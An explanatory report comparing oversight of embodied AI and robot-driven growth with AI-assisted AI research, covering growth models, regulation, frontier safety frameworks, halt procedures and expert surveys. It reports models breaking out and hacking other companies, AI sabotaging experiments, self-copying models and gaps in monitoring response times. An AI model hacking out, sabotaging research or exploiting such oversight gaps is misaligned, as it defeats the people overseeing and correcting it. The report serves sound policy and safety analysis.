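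Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, combines the tables with the mathematician John von Neumann's result on the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. In a simple case, machines are the only product. Suppose each dollar's worth of machines produces $1.20 of output a year, uses up 40 cents of materials and loses 10 cents to wear. This leaves 70 cents for new machines, so the economy can grow at 70% a year and double in about 12 months. With 402 industries, the calculation also has to find the mix of steel, machinery, power and other products that avoids a shortage of any of them.

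Binder assumes that AI can do any human's cognitive work and can control robots, but that nobody invents anything else. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, the first article in his longer series on the subject, and *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* test other assumptions:

| Assumption | Time for the economy to double |
|---|---|
| Existing production methods, with everything reinvested | About 1 year |
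| Half of output goes to consumers | 20 months |
| Clean electricity replaces fossil fuels at today's costs | Closer to 2 years than 1 |
| Robots and computing cost ten times as much, and factories keep today's hours | Just over 2 years |
| Producers switch to methods better suited to robots | 4–8 months |

The costs of robots and chips make little difference, because most of the economy's equipment is neither. Minerals aren't much of an obstacle either, because mining is only about 1% of output and could become far more expensive without slowing growth much. Oil is the exception, since building an economy four times the size of today's would use up most of what remains.

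These figures describe an economy already reorganised around growth, which would make fewer restaurant meals and more machine tools than today's. Binder estimates that if sufficiently capable AI arrived now, total output would take several years to double the first time, and electricity generation would take about four. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Prices of physical goods might rise at first, as investors competed for machinery and builders.

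One reader of the first article thought that the most advanced chip factories were so complex and slow to build that they might hold everything else back by the fourth doubling, if not the first. Binder replied that chips are only a small part of the equipment a robot economy needs, but he conceded that his categories might be too broad to reveal the problem. This matters because an industry that is small in dollar terms can still stop production if nobody can replace what it makes.

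Binder has a better answer for jobs that robots can't do. If people still have to do one task in 20, and all workers move to those tasks, output can grow 20-fold before a shortage of workers limits it. The arithmetic is right, but this works only if people can learn those tasks and live where the work is.

A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, objected that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems fair. Binder makes a strong case that robots able to do everything would multiply quickly, but he assumes AI that can do everything and argues only briefly that it would lead to good robots. Lee and Ajeya Cotra disagree mainly about that step, so the tables can't settle their argument.

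### Why the loop may be stronger in industry

In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a January 2026 episode of Forethought's podcast *ForeCast*, Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill discuss why the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software. The reasoning appears in an earlier paper, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), which compares three loops by their returns, r. Again, r must be above 1 for progress to accelerate.

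Robot production can grow without new ideas, whereas every gain in software requires one. A second robot factory is worth about as much as the first, and twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. So r is already about 1 before the technology improves, and any improvement raises it. Scarce materials could lower r, but in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity.

The paper gives rough chances that each loop would accelerate by itself: 50% for software, 65% for the design of better chips, and 80% for robots that build chips and chip factories. It estimates a 90% chance if all three run together. These figures leave out regulation and other efforts to slow the process. The last figure also assumes robots that can build a chip factory unaided, so it isn't evidence that such robots will arrive soon.

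A feedback loop can also be strong but slow. The paper's example is human population, which grew faster as it grew larger because more people could farm more land and think of more improvements. It took 1,100 years to double from 200 million to 400 million, but only 60 years to double from 1.6 billion to 3.2 billion. By contrast, the software loop is less certain to accelerate, but each cycle could take only months.

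Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives another reason to doubt the software loop. The usual growth models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. In practice, more researchers help only if the work can be split into useful pieces, done at the same time, and recombined. A thousand AI researchers waiting for the same result are no faster than one. The article still predicts that automated research will produce a technological explosion, but it argues that this constraint makes the usual evidence for one less convincing.

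The two loops may matter most in combination. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research fields that help one another, in an economy where higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere lead to a "singularity", where the model's growth becomes infinite, within six years. The six years is not a forecast, since no real economy can grow infinitely. The simulation is more useful as a sign that a little automation outside software might keep the software loop going when it would otherwise fade.

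### The case for broad automation

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that automated research will come first. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published before most of the recent progress in AI research agents, they argue that AI will have its largest economic effect by doing ordinary jobs.

Between 1988 and 2022, output per hour worked in the United States rose by about 1.9% a year. Private research and development (R&D) accounts for about 0.2 percentage points of that and public research for about the same, so research explains only around a fifth of the growth. Half came from giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest from better management and learning on the job. American employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour overall as on R&D labour. An AI that could do any job would therefore bring in far more money from other work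 than from R&D.

Their second argument is that research is hard to automate. They judged that only six of 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job needed abstract reasoning alone, and only one of those six was among the five most important tasks. Tasks that needed more than reasoning included handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. They argue that by the time AI could do all of this, it would already have taken over many jobs that are more routine.

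Finally, they doubt that AI software can improve very far without more chips. Economists use the "elasticity of substitution" to measure how easily one input can replace another. When it is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits output. Estimates for labour and equipment in American manufacturing are around 0.7. If the figure were the same for AI research, and research depended equally on researchers and computing power, ten times as many researchers with the same chips would get about 2.4 times as much done. An unlimited number would get only about five times as much done. Going beyond that would take more chips, and building them would take automation of the physical economy.

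The growth figures are sound, but they measure economic value, and a technology can be dangerous or arrive early without adding much to the economy. A small improvement in weapons design or hacking may barely change productivity statistics but could still decide a war. Companies might also automate their own researchers first, even if other jobs offered a larger market, because AI researchers are expensive and their employers already have the data needed to imitate them.

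The medical scientist is a poor model for the AI researcher, who never handles toxic samples. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that AI research takes place entirely on computers, has clear measures of success and faces no regulatory barriers. Erdil and Barnett's observation that coding tools had not sped up research is also out of date, at least at Anthropic, where METR judges that the pace of progress has roughly doubled.

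The argument about chips is stronger. Nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, as Erdil and Barnett admit, and it may be far from the figure for manufacturing. But if it is close to 0.7, automated research could speed up AI progress several times over before further progress required new factories. In that case AI research would come first, but robots would have to spread before it could go much further.

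Erdil and Barnett expect AI to spread through offices and other workplaces before AI research speeds up sharply, and they expect people to see it happening. They don't predict that robots will come first, either. Many of the ordinary jobs they have in mind, such as running commercial software, involve no physical work.

### How each loop feeds the other

AI research already helps robotics. Language models now plan tasks for robot arms, and the training methods that worked for text also work for movement when developers apply them to recordings of people operating robots remotely. Those recordings also show that hardware isn't the main obstacle, since the machines can do skilled work when a skilled person controls them. Binder points out that people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later to perform surgery and build structures under the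 sea.

If robots mainly lack better control, an advance in AI research could improve them very quickly. A company could send a new model to every robot it had already sold, as carmakers do with driving software. A new model would help much less with weak batteries or joints that wear out. Automated researchers could design better parts, but somebody would still have to make and test them.

Robots could help AI research in three main ways. They could build chip factories and power stations, which would give automated researchers more computing power for experiments. They could record what happens when they push, lift or drop things, the kind of data AI most lacks. They could also earn money to pay for more research. 80,000 Hours argues that without robots an intelligence explosion would eventually stall, because another AI adviser, however brilliant, would no longer be worth the price of the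 chip it ran on.

Robots would mostly help later, because a chip factory takes years to build, while a software update takes hours to install. In Binder's model, even electricity takes four years to double. 80,000 Hours estimates that the number of AI chips produced already doubles roughly every year with human workers. Robots would start to matter for computing power when people could no longer keep up that pace, perhaps because there weren't enough electricians or each doubling needed too many new power stations.

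Physical data could arrive sooner, since even a few thousand working robots would produce a lot of it. But it would mostly help train better robots and help less with the coding and experiments that make up AI research.

So the most likely sequence is that AI research speeds up first and makes robots better, and robots later remove some of the limits on AI research. There could well be a pause between the two stages. Events could also go differently if research hit limits early, or if companies sold millions of fairly simple robots before anyone had automated research.

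### When oversight would be needed

If AI research accelerates first, 80,000 Hours expects the fastest part to last between 3 and 12 months, in a world that otherwise looks much like today's. The main dangers would be a sudden loss of control and a sudden concentration of power in one company. A law that took two years to pass would come too late unless legislators had started at least a year before anything dramatic happened. People outside the company might not know the process had begun, because it could consist entirely of programs running in existing data centres. Rules on what companies must report, and on who can stop a training run, would therefore have to be in place beforehand.

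Robots would give more warning than faster AI research. Officials can count factories and power stations, and the first stage would involve large numbers of people who knew that an AI was directing them. But officials could easily misjudge how much time was left. Forethought estimates that companies had made fewer than 100,000 humanoids by 2025. Going from 100,000 to 100 million takes about ten doublings, and seven-eighths of the robots appear in the last three. A government that waited until there were 12.5 million would have three years to act if the number of robots doubled every year. If the first doubling took a year and growth then sped up at the rate in the earlier example, the government would have about six months.

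Countries would also have reasons not to wait for one another. Binder notes that if production doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start can produce four times as much, including weapons. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to build advanced AI and still win the race to industrial dominance. If so, controls on AI research would not prevent the industrial race, and governments would need some agreement on military robots before the factories were running.

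If Erdil and Barnett are right, the changes will be slower and much easier to see. Waves of job losses would make AI a major political issue before it could transform science or the economy. 80,000 Hours estimates that this would take 5 to 20 years and names gradual disempowerment as the main danger, in which people lose influence bit by bit as AI does more of what society once needed them for. Governments could adjust their rules along the way, but it would be hard to decide when to intervene, since each step might look harmless and make money for somebody.

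Even the slower course is fast by historical standards. 80,000 Hours describes an Epoch AI model in which growth comes mainly from investment in chips and automation. In that model, the economy doubles within five years and is 30 times larger after 15 years.

The 80,000 Hours article describes a mixture of the two as quite likely. AI progress might slow after 2028 as computing power became harder to expand, and automated research might take off only in the 2030s. Regulators would have several more years to prepare, but by then there could be far more robots in factories, warehouses and armies, all able to run whatever the automated researchers produced. Who can update those robots and who can switch them off would need to be settled before the research took off.

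## What oversight does each risk have, and where are the gaps?

Robot makers must obey safety laws, many of them older than modern AI, and officials can take their machines off the market, while companies that use AI to do AI research mostly follow rules they wrote themselves. Both arrangements have gaps, and four questions help to find them: can outsiders see the activity, has anyone defined how much danger is too much, who can stop the activity, and can people correct mistakes afterwards?

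### Can outsiders see it?

Machines in public places are hard to hide, and some laws make them easier to track. American carmakers must report serious crashes involving driverless or driver-assistance systems, and researchers used such reports to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. Drones in the United States must broadcast their identity, location and altitude.

When another kind of robot hurts someone, investigators often depend on what the machine recorded. The EU's Machinery Regulation, a binding law that applies from January 20, 2027, requires companies to keep data about a machine's safety-related decisions for a year. The EU's AI Act requires at least six months for high-risk systems. A company can satisfy both rules by keeping the data for a year, though Perlo and colleagues call them contradictory. Their more serious complaint concerns the Machinery Regulation's requirement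 that people can always correct a machine to keep it safe. The regulation doesn't specify who should be watching the machine, or make clear whether "correct" means steering the robot in the moment or sending it new software later.

Robots' effects on work are harder to see than their accidents. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) describes a warehouse where mobile robots begin to carry goods while people still pick, pack and check them. Everyone keeps their job, so employment statistics show no change, but workers may lose hours or have less control over their pace. Counting robots doesn't help much either. Factories worldwide had 177 industrial robots per 10,000 employees in 2024, but that figure doesn't show which tasks the robots took over or how many run on general AI models.

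"Governance lag" is the delay between a change in how a technology is used and an effective public response. Liu divides it into three:

- Observational lag is the time before a government can reliably see the change.
- Institutional lag is the time it then takes to act. A new legal duty or a formal review counts as acting, but a public statement doesn't.
- Distributive lag is the time before help, such as retraining or wage insurance, reaches the people who lost out.

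To shorten all three, Liu wants large users of robots to report regularly on what the robots do, and wants certain figures to trigger a review. For example, a warehouse operator might face a review if its robots' working hours rose by more than 20% in a year while people's hours on the same tasks fell by more than 10%. Liu acknowledges that nobody has tested these numbers.

Liu calls governance lag the biggest risk of embodied AI because it determines whether people catch the other harms in time. That reasoning applies at least as well to AI-assisted AI research. Suppose a government needs a year to notice a change and two more to respond. Over those three years, the number of robots would grow eightfold if it doubled every year, while the length of task that AI can complete would grow about 35-fold if it doubled every seven months.

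Governments can also see much less of this research, because it takes place on a company's own computers. Many rules for AI models apply only when a company releases a model to the public, but the company can use it for research long before then. For example, it might finish a model in January, use it to write training code from February, and release it in June. If the law required safety tests before release, the company could run them in May, after the model had spent three months helping to build its successor. The company would not have to run the tests at all if it kept the model for internal use.

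This gap already matters. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI used Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra internally before their public release, and that recent high-profile incidents involved models the public couldn't use. When Clymer, Duan and colleagues wrote *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* in April 2025, the American and British government institutes that test AI had no way to track internal models.

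Some laws now cover companies' internal use of AI models. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, or SB 53, requires large developers to publish a frontier safety framework, which sets out which AI capabilities trigger which safeguards. The framework must cover models that only the company uses. New York's RAISE Act has a similar requirement. California can fine developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, although Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models also have binding duties. They can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice and giving their frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

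According to IFP, neither state law requires disclosures specific to automated AI research, and neither would have required OpenAI to disclose the July 2026 breakout, in which its models hacked into other companies. Two bills introduced in Congress that summer would go further. The FRONTIER Act would require confidential reports to the Department of Commerce on catastrophic risks from internal use, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require reports on internal models that can substantially speed up or automate AI research without prompting.

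Governments would also have to decide what to ask for. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures and suggest that governments begin by collecting a few of them in confidence:

- how much AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to start a large training run
- how often AI systems try to subvert the research, for example by sabotaging an experiment
- how a company divides its computing power between different kinds of work
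- what share of research spending goes on computing

Any one of these figures could mislead on its own. A company might spend a larger share of its budget on computing because AI is replacing its researchers, or only because chips have become more expensive. Chan and colleagues would worry more about a combination, such as AI taking part in more big decisions while more defects turn up in its work. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish some similar figures, but they choose which ones.

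### Has anyone defined how much danger is too much?

Safety standards and laws cover many robots. International standards for robots that work beside people limit how hard the machine may press or strike, with lower limits for the face than for the hand. Companies can usually choose whether to follow a standard, but the Machinery Regulation binds anyone who sells machines in the EU. It says a robot must not act "beyond its defined task and movement space". Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is more demanding than a comparison with all drivers.

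Such limits work best for a machine with a known job. The EU rule is strict if a home robot's defined task is to load the dishwasher, but it permits nearly anything if the task is "housework". Perlo and colleagues find no adequate process for certifying robots that move freely through homes, shops and schools, and they think it unrealistic to expect laboratories that test locks and materials to judge an AI system. Certifiers also have few reliable ways to test, for example, whether a robot resists jailbreaks or behaves as well in a real kitchen as it did in simulation.

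More rules are coming, but slowly. An amendment in July 2026 delayed the AI Act's stricter duties for "high-risk" systems until December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI that is part of a product with its own EU safety law. A dedicated international safety standard for humanoids will probably not arrive until mid-2028, so a company that starts selling humanoids in Europe in 2027 will have to meet general machinery rules before that standard exists. In February 2026 China released a national system of standards for humanoids and embodied AI. It sets priorities in six areas, so manufacturers know what kinds of standard to expect, but Liu points out that it doesn't set up regular reporting on where robots are working or how they affect workers.

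Embodied machines designed to kill people have some of the weakest limits, because these rules largely exclude weapons. The AI Act exempts military systems, and the only measure on weapons that Perlo and colleagues mention is a United Nations resolution that began discussions on lethal autonomous weapons.

For AI research, the closest thing to a danger threshold is in the companies' own frontier safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" threshold if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to "those researchers' 2024 baseline". OpenAI must then meet a higher standard for protecting the model against theft.

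A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold if it is "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)". It can qualify either by being "a superhuman research-scientist agent" or by causing a generational model improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in one-fifth of the wall-clock time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

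The speed test would be met very late. In the framework's example, a generation of progress takes four weeks instead of about 20. If "several months" means four, AI would have produced about four new generations before the test was met. The thresholds are also far apart. If the pace of progress at OpenAI doubled, as METR thinks it roughly has at Anthropic, it would still be well short of the fivefold speedup.

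The superhuman scientist criterion is supposed to give earlier warning, but *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online critique, objects that the framework never explains what would qualify. AI already beats people at some narrow research tasks, so whether the criterion has been met depends heavily on the definition. The High threshold is also hard to measure, because researchers are poor judges of how much AI helps them.

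OpenAI also decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold. An internal group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees them. According to the critique, outside organisations helped test GPT-5.5 for biological and cybersecurity risks, but none tested it for self-improvement.

No law specifically requires any of this. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with the laws in California and the EU. The document's risk tiers cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Self-improvement has no tier of its own, though it may overlap with loss of control.

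Other companies' frameworks are no firmer. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. In many of the frameworks, the company says only that it "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, so it could do nothing without breaking its promise. Some also measure risk relative to competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together. The scores cover only written promises, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. A company that copied the best practice of each of its peers would score 54%, so the criteria aren't impossibly strict.

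Clymer and colleagues offer a threshold that is easier to check. They consider most of a company's internal research and engineering automated when losing its AI agents would hurt productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. OpenAI's November survey asked its researchers almost this question. Their median answer was 40% of staff, which is not far from the threshold. One survey at one company is weak evidence, but other companies could easily run the same survey.

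Clymer and colleagues think that by the time a company reaches that point, it should thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its models and be able to detect AI agents that misuse its computers. They want stronger measures before AI can rapidly reach catastrophic capabilities with little human help, including prompt warnings to governments and security that can stop spies and the AI itself from stealing the software. They estimated in April 2025 that most of these practices would take more than two years to prepare, so a company that began then would still not be ready at the end of 2026.

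### Who can stop it?

Regulators can stop driverless cars because companies need permission to operate them. In October 2023 a robotaxi from the American company Cruise hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet (six metres) while trying to pull over. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because officials said the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. China stopped issuing new permits after Baidu's cars stalled in Wuhan. It is less clear who is in charge of other robots. Perlo and colleagues ask whether a new consumer protection body with expertise in AI should oversee home robots, or whether existing testing laboratories should.

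AI companies don't need a permit to train a model or use it for research, so in practice they decide for themselves whether to do so. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model from the EU market, but the company could still use it for experiments in California.

There is some evidence of how well that works. After its models broke out in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning training for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had also found that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It began to monitor the model much more closely, which took roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Some training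 of Astra continued under stricter security, so in practice the threshold led to new safeguards and a partial halt.

A voluntary threshold can therefore slow a company down, even at considerable cost. But OpenAI slowed only after the breakout, and critics thought it should have acted sooner. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who argued that if the breakout didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how its threshold worked. The company said in August that it would revise the framework, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows it was still applying the existing one in September, when Astra became the first model it rated Critical, for cybersecurity.

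A company that slows down alone also risks losing ground to its rivals. That was the concern behind "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 28, 2026, that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of ...". Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reports 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that both companies endorsed the letter.

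The letter asked for the ability to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown, and it didn't define "pace". IFP has tried to turn this request into a conditional policy. The government and companies would first agree which kinds of automated research could cause severe and irreversible harm, and at what level. If a company crossed that level, it would have incentives to move staff and computing power to safety research, to defences against AI attacks, or to getting more use out of existing models. Under this policy, AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

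The condition makes the proposal more acceptable to people who doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen, since nothing would slow down if they were right. But the hardest part is setting the thresholds, which don't exist yet. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, to draft them with the industry, and IFP doesn't claim that current research justifies triggering them. Pacing would also need a way to check on companies abroad. American courts can enforce a rule on American companies, but a deal with China would require technology to verify how each side was using its chips, and most of that technology hasn't been built.

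In September 2026, OpenAI proposed international technical standards on self-improvement. They would include common measurements, rules for reporting incidents, and warning signs that would trigger immediate human review. InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) explains that each country would decide whether to put the standards into law, and that OpenAI doesn't intend them as a system for licensing or approving models. The standards would help governments notice a problem but wouldn't give anyone new power to stop it.

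The newest US arrangement is also voluntary. AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in December that six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies may hire auditors a month before it is clear what the auditors should check. Even so, auditors with enough access could see internal research that companies don't have to make public under current law.

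Bodkin and colleagues suggest that such auditors carry out "comprehension audits", because they worry that people approve AI's work without understanding it. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who says he barely looks at raw code any more. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research, such as a change to how the company trains its models, and question the people responsible for up to about 90 minutes. Those people would have to explain its design, its code and the decisions behind it without asking an AI for the answers. If they couldn't, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work, including internal use, until somebody understood it. A team that kept failing would lose its authority to release anything and would have to undo earlier releases.

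The auditors would need to check only a sample. If a company misunderstood a quarter of its work, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one case. If it misunderstood 5%, the auditors would need 90 audits for the same chance. Like other spot checks, the audits would probably miss a single hidden flaw. Staff also wouldn't have to explain why a model behaves as it does, because nobody in the field can do that reliably. A team could therefore pass without knowing that its model had learned a harmful goal. Still, the audits would turn a vague promise of human oversight into a test that a company could visibly fail. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published safety regime for leading AI developers that has such a test.

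### Can people correct mistakes afterwards?

Manufacturers can often repair a fault in every machine they have sold. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, and it sent out a software update to address the problem. The recall didn't settle the matter, but the road safety regulator could see that more crashes had followed, and it opened an investigation into whether the update had been enough.

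The law can also compensate people who are hurt, if someone is clearly responsible. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, a company takes the driver's place in law while the car drives itself. In Germany, the person behind the wheel still counts as the driver if the car can ask them to take over. For more autonomous cars, the "keeper" (roughly, the owner) is liable for injuries even without being at fault. Perlo and colleagues object that this overlooks the manufacturer and whoever updated the software. That's a fair point about who should pay in the end, but the rule spares the victim from having to work out which company's code failed. A patient injured by an autonomous surgical robot may still have to work that out.

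Lost work is harder to remedy. American employers often have to give notice before mass layoffs, but this requirement doesn't protect warehouse staff whose hours shrink a little each month. Liu proposes funds that would automatically start paying for retraining and wage insurance, with money from employers or a charge on the use of robots. Countries could set up these funds before robots improve, though too high a charge would discourage the use of helpful machines.

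Mistakes in AI research are often easy to reverse until they affect a model's training. After that, the company may have to retrain the model, and Bodkin and colleagues warn that the company may be unable to detect the flaw. It would also have to check any successors the model helped build.

Oversight also depends on how quickly staff can stop a model. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes safeguards that OpenAI published in November. The company trains models without an internet connection, work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. Deciding to give the order may take much longer. Under the system OpenAI described in August, it aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of noticing something worrying, and staff then had another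 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the activity. These two steps could together take an hour, and an AI agent can do a lot in that time.

If spies steal a model, or it copies itself to computers elsewhere, its developer can't recall it the way Tesla recalled its cars. Clymer and colleagues add that a stolen model capable of research could keep improving, so it might be fairly harmless when stolen and dangerous a year later.

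| Question | Embodied AI | AI-assisted AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders see it? | Crashes and serious accidents, mostly; gradual effects on work, hardly at all | Only what companies publish, plus limited reports that the law requires |
| Is there a danger threshold? | Yes for cars and factory robots; not yet for humanoids in homes | Only in companies' own policies |
| Who can stop it? | Regulators and courts, as well as the company | In practice, the company |
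| Can people correct mistakes? | Usually, through recalls and compensation; injuries and lost work may be permanent | Usually, while the company still controls the model and can find the flaw |

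## Which risk do researchers put first, and do the arguments hold?

AI-assisted AI research has weaker oversight than most robots do, but that doesn't make it the more urgent problem, because a poorly supervised risk can still be small. In one set of 2025 interviews, most researchers ranked AI-assisted AI research among the worst AI risks, but the interviewers didn't ask them about robots.

### What 25 researchers thought

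Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to talk about automated AI research in August and September 2025, and 25 agreed. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four used to work at one. Nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

Twenty of the 25 researchers called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. In 18 transcripts, the researcher described it as amplifying other AI risks, and one said it "just speeds up other threat models". In 17, the researcher feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Concentration of power came up in only six.

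Sixteen of the 25 researchers expressed some doubt about explosive growth, so at least 11 had such doubts and still considered the risk severe. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

Every participant from a leading company described regular internal discussions about the subject, and most saw a fairly clear path to automation. Academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas, and most of the participants with little concern were academics. One participant said that an academic who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

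*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), a summary for general readers, lists possible reasons for the split. Company researchers see progress before anyone else, which should make them better informed. But believers are more likely to join these companies, and the companies have to impress investors, both of which could make their staff overconfident. The interviews can't show which effect is larger. Company researchers have since been right that AI agents would soon do a good deal of research work, but that doesn't settle whether progress will become explosive.

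Participants also disagreed about "red lines", limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. Even supporters saw problems with them. Precise limits, such as benchmark scores, are easy to enforce but may have little to do with the danger, while broad ones, such as "autonomous self-improvement", are more relevant but very hard to measure. One company researcher expected verification to be "a nightmare", while a former company researcher called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Almost all participants favoured more transparency.

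### Twenty or fourteen?

Bodkin and colleagues report a lower count. They cite a figure in the interview study as showing that 14 of the 25 interviewees considered automated AI research a serious or primary AI risk. The figure sorts people into "minimal concern", "serious risk" and "primary AI risk". These groups add up to 25, so the difference can't come from leaving out people with unclear views. If 14 is right, the other 11 had minimal concern, which is hard to reconcile with the study's headline count of 20.

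The two numbers probably come from different ways of coding the interviews. Field identified the themes by hand, but for the figures the researchers had Claude read each transcript and assign it a category. They don't explain how they counted the 20. Another headline number has the same problem. They report that 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research models for internal use, but in the figure for that question only 10 of the 20 people with clear views expected this, and six gave mixed answers.

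Some participants may also have thought that automated research would be terrible but probably wouldn't happen soon. One method could count such a person as seeing a severe risk and the other as having minimal concern. A recount may be impossible, because the researchers told participants they would delete the transcripts when the study ended. The safest conclusion is that between 56% and 80% of the participants saw a serious risk.

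Even the higher figure wouldn't represent AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement. Ten more came through recommendations and personal contacts, including contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study. The team deliberately included dissenters, but people who find a subject unimportant seldom write papers about it or spend an hour discussing it. Only one person coded the themes, so there was no check on his judgement. The interviewers also asked directly whether automated research might amplify other risks, so it is less striking that 18 people thought it might.

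The study's biggest limitation for comparing the two risks is that no interview question mentions robots. The interviewers asked how worried people were "compared to other AI risks" and let them choose which risks to compare. Someone who works on language models might have thought of bioweapons or misinformation, so the study can't show whether any participant would put automated research above autonomous weapons.

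### Surveys of experts and the public

No published survey seems to have asked people to rank the two risks against each other. The closest is a Delphi study, in which experts rate risks anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then change their ratings. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. Neither embodied AI nor AI-assisted AI research is listed as a separate risk. The study includes "AI development" as one of several abilities under dangerous capabilities, and lethal autonomous weapons under weapons and cyberattacks.

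| | Dangerous capabilities | Weapons and cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Average severity, from 1 to 5 | 3.49 | 3.49 |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2030 under current practices | 21.5% | 21.0% |
| Chance of catastrophe with cost-effective safeguards | 12% | 12% |
| Experts who put it among their top three concerns | 21.6% | 26.8% |

The two columns are nearly tied, but they don't correspond exactly to the two risks. The first also covers deception, manipulation and AI that copies itself, while the second includes malware and biological weapons but not driverless cars or household robots. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew well, so the ratings in the two columns come partly from different people.

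The probabilities look alarming partly because the study defines a catastrophe broadly, as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion of damage, even if nobody dies. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of only 0.01–0.35% by 2030.

In a much larger survey of 4,260 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their biggest worry (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). Malicious use came first at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Each person could name only one worry, so the other 97% didn't necessarily dismiss existential risk. Someone who feared automated research might have written about control of AI (4%) or concentrated power (4%) instead. The survey took place in summer 2024, before AI agents did much research, so it is a poor guide to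 what researchers think now.

Surveys of the public come closer to covering robots. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., reports how 403 Americans rated 16 concerns in October 2025. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest. Autonomous weapons, listed as "slaughterbots", ranked sixth, and nothing about superintelligence or self-improvement was in the top eight. The differences between most of the concerns were too small to rank them reliably.

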